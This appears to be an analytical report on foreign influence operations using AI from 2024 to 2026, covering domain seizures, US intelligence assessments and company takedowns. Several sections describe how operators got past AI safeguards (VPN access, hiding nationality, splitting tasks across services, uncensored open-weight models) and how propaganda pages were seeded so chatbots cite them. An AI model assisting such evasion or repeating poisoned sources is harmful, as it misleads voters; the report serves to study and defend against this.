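In a domain seizure, the company that manages the domain locks it and redirects it to FBI-controlled servers, where visitors see a seizure notice. The operators can't transfer the name or continue to publish there, and nobody else can acquire it for the same purpose. But the operators keep their staff, their files and any software stored elsewhere.

The loss probably disrupted Meliorator more than Doppelganger. Meliorator's operators ran email servers on the two seized domains, and the software needed email accounts from those servers to register personas on X. CyberScoop reported that the warrants, issued on 27 June, ordered the registrar Namecheap to redirect both domains to the FBI. X then suspended the remaining accounts named in the court documents. The operation lost its existing personas and its means of creating more, at least until the developers set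 up new domains. The joint advisory also gave other platforms technical details for recognising the software.

Doppelganger's operators often replaced their web addresses. In July 2023 VIGINUM, the French agency that monitors foreign digital interference, publicly identified RRN's website as part of the campaign. A week later someone leased a new address for RRN for $42.90. In other cases the operators moved a news brand to a similar address with a different ending.

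They did much the same after the American seizures. Within about a month, the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab had found twelve new sites, which it described in *Doppelganger websites persist one month following US government seizures* (2024). The sites repeated the campaign's earlier features and narratives and had connections to the seized domains. The lab concluded that the same people were very likely behind them.

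No comparable evidence has emerged that Meliorator resumed. The action may have worked, or the developers may have rebuilt the software under another name with accounts that nobody has linked to the original. Losing these domains did not cut Russian operators off from AI. OpenAI later banned another group of ChatGPT accounts, very likely run from Russia, that were promoting a supposed research institute.

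## How the judgement stands after the evidence of 2025 and 2026

US officials said much less in public about AI and foreign influence after 2024. The later evidence comes mostly from AI companies, outside researchers and second-hand accounts of classified reports. Most of it still fits the description of AI as an "accelerant". The clearest change is in distribution. Russian propagandists have found a way to get their claims into AI chatbots' answers.

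### The official record since 2024

In 2025 the intelligence agencies finished a classified review of the 2024 presidential election. They found no evidence that any foreign adversary had successfully interfered in it, according to *No evidence of successful foreign meddling in 2024 election, spy agencies found* (Matishak, 2026). They did find influence campaigns by Russia, Iran and China. Russia's was the most significant and favoured Trump, while China tried to affect particular races. This matches what ODNI had published before the vote. ODNI was supposed to declassify the review in 2025 but had not done so by late September 2026, so outsiders could not see whether the agencies had revised their view of AI.

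Gabbard presented ODNI's 2026 Annual Threat Assessment on 18 March. It is the first edition with a section devoted to technology, according to *2026 US Annual Threat Assessment*, a commentary by the British research group BISI. But ODNI has paid less attention to AI as a propaganda tool since 2024, according to Defense One's *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026). In 2024 ODNI wrote that authoritarian governments might use AI to generate fake content. In 2025 it mentioned Russian deepfakes without discussing their purpose or consequences. The 2026 edition has no meaningful discussion of AI in disinformation or elections.

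In 2026, ODNI discussed AI in relation to war, economic competition and hacking. It called China the most capable competitor in AI and wrote that the technology had influenced targeting in recent conflicts. In *DNI Gabbard Opening Statement as Delivered to SSCI*, Gabbard (2026) told senators that AI would "likely accelerate these threats in the cyber domain". Officials were still describing AI as an accelerant, but of cyberattacks. Neither that speech nor the prepared text in ODNI's *DNI Gabbard Releases 2026 Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community* (2026) connects AI with foreign influence on American voters.

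The assessment also left out foreign threats to elections, for the first time since 2017. At the hearing, Senator Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the intelligence committee, asked Gabbard whether she was saying there was no such threat to the midterms. Gabbard replied that the document "matches the prioritization of threats", according to The Record's *US intelligence chief grilled on absence of election threats in security assessment*. Nextgov's *Annual intelligence assessment doesn't address foreign threats to US elections* (2026) reported that she also said the agencies remained focused on any intelligence that showed a potential foreign threat, and that there had been none so far. Warner said the omission meant the agencies could no longer speak honestly about the subject.

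Gabbard's answer is hard to reconcile with the previous year's classified review, in which the agencies described campaigns by three governments. She may have meant that nobody had yet seen an operation aimed at the midterms, which were more than seven months away. Warner's explanation also goes further than the evidence, because the omission shows that priorities had changed but not that anyone had silenced the analysts.

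By September, officials were again briefing Congress on foreign influence. According to Matishak, they indicated that a wider variety of groups was now running campaigns because AI tools had spread, and they mentioned Hezbollah, the Iran-backed Lebanese militia. This is the closest thing to an official update of the 2024 judgement. It supports Knapp's earlier claim that AI lets less capable adversaries do more, but it is not evidence that their campaigns work better. The officials also said that, unlike in 2024, they would not issue public warnings before the vote.

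Congress received another classified assessment in October. Warner and Representative Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House intelligence committee, described parts of it to reporters on 21 October. *Democrat lawmakers say Russia is aiming to undermine party ahead of midterms* (Matishak, 2026) reports that they said Russia was trying to damage the Democratic Party and voters' confidence, and that China, Iran and North Korea were running their own influence efforts. Himes said nothing suggested "either the capability or the intent to do interference". His wording is less precise than that of ODNI's 2024 memo, which said some of these governments could get into election-related networks. Both men are Democrats describing a classified document about attacks on their own party, so their account needs some caution. The reported remarks do not mention AI.

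The federal warnings that did appear in October concerned other dangers. The FBI (2026) published notices about threats to election workers, election crimes and scams. The FBI and CISA then warned that criminals could use AI to write convincing phishing messages, which trick people into giving up passwords, according to EconoTimes' *FBI, CISA Warn of AI Cyber Threats Ahead of US Midterms* (2026). Two days before the vote, CNN reported that intelligence officials were tracking "familiar efforts" by Russia, China and Iran, as quoted in Political Wire's *Election Officials Brace for Foreign Threats* (2026). "Familiar" suggests continuity, but it is the reporters' description, not an agency's finding.

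### Getting past the companies' restrictions

ODNI said in 2024 that the risk depended partly on whether foreign actors could evade the restrictions on commercial AI tools and stay undetected. Evading the restrictions has proved fairly easy. OpenAI does not allow access from Russia, but *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (OpenAI, 2026) describes Russian operators who reached ChatGPT through VPNs, which hide a user's location. They wrote their instructions in Russian, asked mostly for comments in English and told ChatGPT to hide any linguistic clue to their nationality.

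OpenAI banned the accounts and traced their posts to the International Burke Institute, a self-described community of experts with an address in Israel. OpenAI checked 36 articles on the institute's website and found that 34 came from elsewhere online, some under the wrong author's name. Fortune (2026) found that the institute's listed experts included people who had died before it was founded. Fortune also reports that the institute rejects the charge that it is not a legitimate think tank. OpenAI observed that even a supporting use of AI, such as writing a few promotional posts with ChatGPT, can expose the operation behind it.

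The models also refuse some requests. In a China-linked case, someone asked ChatGPT for short comments insulting Li Ying, a Chinese dissident known as "Teacher Li". The models refused to write inflammatory or personal attacks on him, according to OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026). Refusals are less useful when a request looks innocent, such as translating an article or polishing an email to an editor, unless the company knows who is asking.

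Bans do not keep operators out for good, either. OpenAI exposed a Russian operation called Stop News in October 2024, and a year later it was banning accounts that were again trying to make content for the operation, according to OpenAI's *Operation “Stop News”* (2025). Exposure can also come too late to help voters. In September 2026, about a year after Moldova's 2025 parliamentary elections, Anthropic said it had disabled accounts that used its Claude models to create editorial content and distribute it to Russian state media. Some of the content had amplified fabricated claims about Moldova's president, Maia Sandu, before the vote, according to Drozdiak's *Russia, China and Iran Harness AI for US Midterm Disinformation* (Bloomberg, 2026).

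All of these are operations that a company caught, and others may have gone unnoticed.

### Using models outside one company's view

Operators can make themselves harder to trace by dividing the work among several AI services. OpenAI reported in *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) that it was seeing this increasingly often by late 2025. The operators of Stop News used ChatGPT to write prompts apparently meant for other companies' video generators. Each company then sees only part of the operation, and a refusal from one does little to hinder the operators if another will do the same work.

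An operator can avoid the companies by running an open-weight model, which anyone can download and use on their own computers. Recorded Future, a threat intelligence company, reported in *CopyCop Deepens Its Playbook with New Websites and Targets* (2025) that CopyCop, a Russian network of fake news sites, was running its own uncensored versions of Llama 3, an open-weight model from Meta. Meta therefore could not read the network's prompts or shut off its access.

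In 2024, ODNI asked whether foreign actors could develop sophisticated models of their own. That test now looks too demanding, because a propagandist can download a model and get the same privacy without the expense of building one. A downloaded model may be weaker than the best commercial models, but writing short political articles for a fake news site doesn't require the best model.

Public evidence is not enough to tell how common this is. OpenAI and Anthropic publish the most detailed reports on state misuse, but neither company has a record of how a model running on a computer in Moscow is used.

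### Planning and targeting

In 2024 officials talked mainly about AI producing content. In October 2026 Warner told Bloomberg that AI tools could also help foreign actors plan operations, identify audiences and work out how to be more effective. He called this "a significant evolution in the threat".

OpenAI published two more cases that month. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) and *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) summarise them. The table lists them alongside the Burke Institute case.

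| Operation | What AI did | What the operators did by other means | Reported reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burke Institute, promoted from Russia | Wrote social media posts and replies; made logos; summarised Telegram channels | Filled a website largely with copied articles | Few views for typical posts; generally 10,000 to 20,000 followers for each Telegram channel |
| Social Research Center, run by Russians in Latin America | Mostly wrote internal reports; also made fake leaked documents | Employed local researchers who did not know whom they worked for | Category 5 on the Breakout Scale, the highest OpenAI has given an operation it disrupted |
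| Invented journalists, run from Iran | Refined articles and pitches to editors; wrote social media comments | Placed the articles under false names | Almost 100 articles, in about a dozen online outlets |

These cases support Warner on planning more than on targeting. The Russians in Latin America used ChatGPT mainly to report to an unidentified superior, and Drozdiak adds that it helped them set up the center and hire staff. Someone working on the Burke Institute campaign repeatedly asked for summaries of what its Telegram channels were doing. This administrative help was useful and probably saved time, but it is not the same as a model working out which voters in Ohio would respond to which message.

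It is also uncertain whether any of this was aimed at the midterms. Bloomberg's article opens by stating that Russia, Iran and China were using AI to "turbocharge" disinformation before the vote, but its next paragraph reports only that officials and researchers feared foreign actors could turn their AI-assisted planning on the midterms, "although it wasn't clear they were currently doing so". Leah Siskind of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, pointed to evidence of the strategy in Europe and asked why the same actors would not use it in the United States. Her argument is a good reason to look for such operations, but it does not establish that they took place.

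Bret Schafer of the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, which studies extremism and disinformation, was most worried about AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision. Schafer said a foreign actor could now easily use them to run a whole campaign, from reconnaissance to distribution. The word "revolutionary" would fit such a campaign better than anything officials described in 2024, since Doppelganger needed separate teams for most of those jobs. Company investigators have not published a case of agents running an entire state influence operation against American voters.

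### Reaching an audience

Officials thought in 2024 that foreign actors were behind in distributing AI-made content. The Iranian operation suggests that these actors have found at least one way around the problem, which is to get articles accepted by established news sites. Unlike a new fake account, these sites already have readers, and they lend their credibility to what they publish. AI helped produce fluent pitches and clean copy, where a foreign writer is most likely to give himself away. The articles were mostly about the Iran war, and some of the operation's material dealt with US politics. However, deceiving editors is an old technique, and a hundred published articles may still have had few readers.

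The Russian operation in Latin America apparently spread further, but less of its reach can be attributed to AI. The Breakout Scale uses six categories to measure how far an operation spreads beyond its own accounts, and Category 5 is for operations that prominent people amplify. OpenAI says that in most cases it did not see the operators use its models to make campaign content, and much of the center's published work was original research by its unwitting staff. In the Burke Institute campaign, by contrast, ChatGPT wrote the promotional posts, and OpenAI put the operation at the lower end of Category 3. The operation that depended more on human employees apparently spread further, but two cases are too few to establish a general rule.

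Some claims about the Latin American operation's success came from its operators, who wrote to a superior that news outlets had picked up their false stories. They had the same reason to exaggerate as Doppelganger's contractors.

Chatbots are a newer route for foreign influence. CASM Technology, a laboratory that studies the integrity of online information, found that Russian actors had deliberately targeted AI chatbots over traditional search engines. In tests covering 3,000 queries, the chatbots cited a propaganda group's falsehoods as legitimate nearly 500 times, or about one time in six. The British think tank Demos published the results in July 2026, according to Drozdiak.

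The method exploits gaps in the material chatbots can read. Many chatbots answer questions by finding relevant web pages and drawing on them, so if a propagandist publishes many pages about an obscure claim, those may be almost the only ones available. Many mainstream media companies make this easier by blocking AI firms from copying their sites. The Global Disinformation Index, which rates the reliability of news sources, reported in October that chatbots can also draw on state media by accident, especially when other information on a topic is scarce.

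The one-in-six rate applies to the questions in the test, not to everything people ask a chatbot, because a question that touches on a Russian fabrication is much more likely to produce one than a question about polling hours. A citation also does not show that anybody believed the claim. But the Pew Research Center estimates that roughly half of American adults now use chatbots. They go to chatbots for answers, whereas a Doppelganger article could reach a reader only if someone clicked on an advert or a link from a stranger.

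This is the best evidence that the 2024 view of distribution is out of date. The word "accelerant" also fits less well here, because the AI is acting as a new intermediary between the propagandist and the public rather than helping the propagandist write faster. It belongs to an American company that never agreed to this role. The counterargument is that people have manipulated search engines in much the same way for decades, and chatbots are just the next target. Which view is right depends largely on whether people trust a chatbot's answer more than a page of search results, which the citation test did not measure.

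### Effects on opinion

*Generative propaganda* (Wack et al., 2025), published in PNAS Nexus, came closest to testing the accelerant claim on a real operation. It examined DCWeekly, a Russian-linked propaganda site that posed as an American news outlet. After the site began using generative AI, it published more articles on a wider range of subjects. In a survey experiment, the AI-assisted articles were about as persuasive as the older ones.

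So the operators produced more propaganda without a loss of quality, which is almost exactly what officials meant by lower cost and greater volume. The study found no large increase in persuasiveness. Its participants had agreed to read the articles, whereas DCWeekly had to find its own readers, and voters could scroll past what it published. The experiment therefore measured how persuasive the text was, not what the operation achieved.

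No comparable measurement exists for the 2026 midterms. Drozdiak notes that making one would be difficult, partly because a foreign campaign may aim to change opinion on a broad subject, such as support for Ukraine, rather than the result in a particular district.
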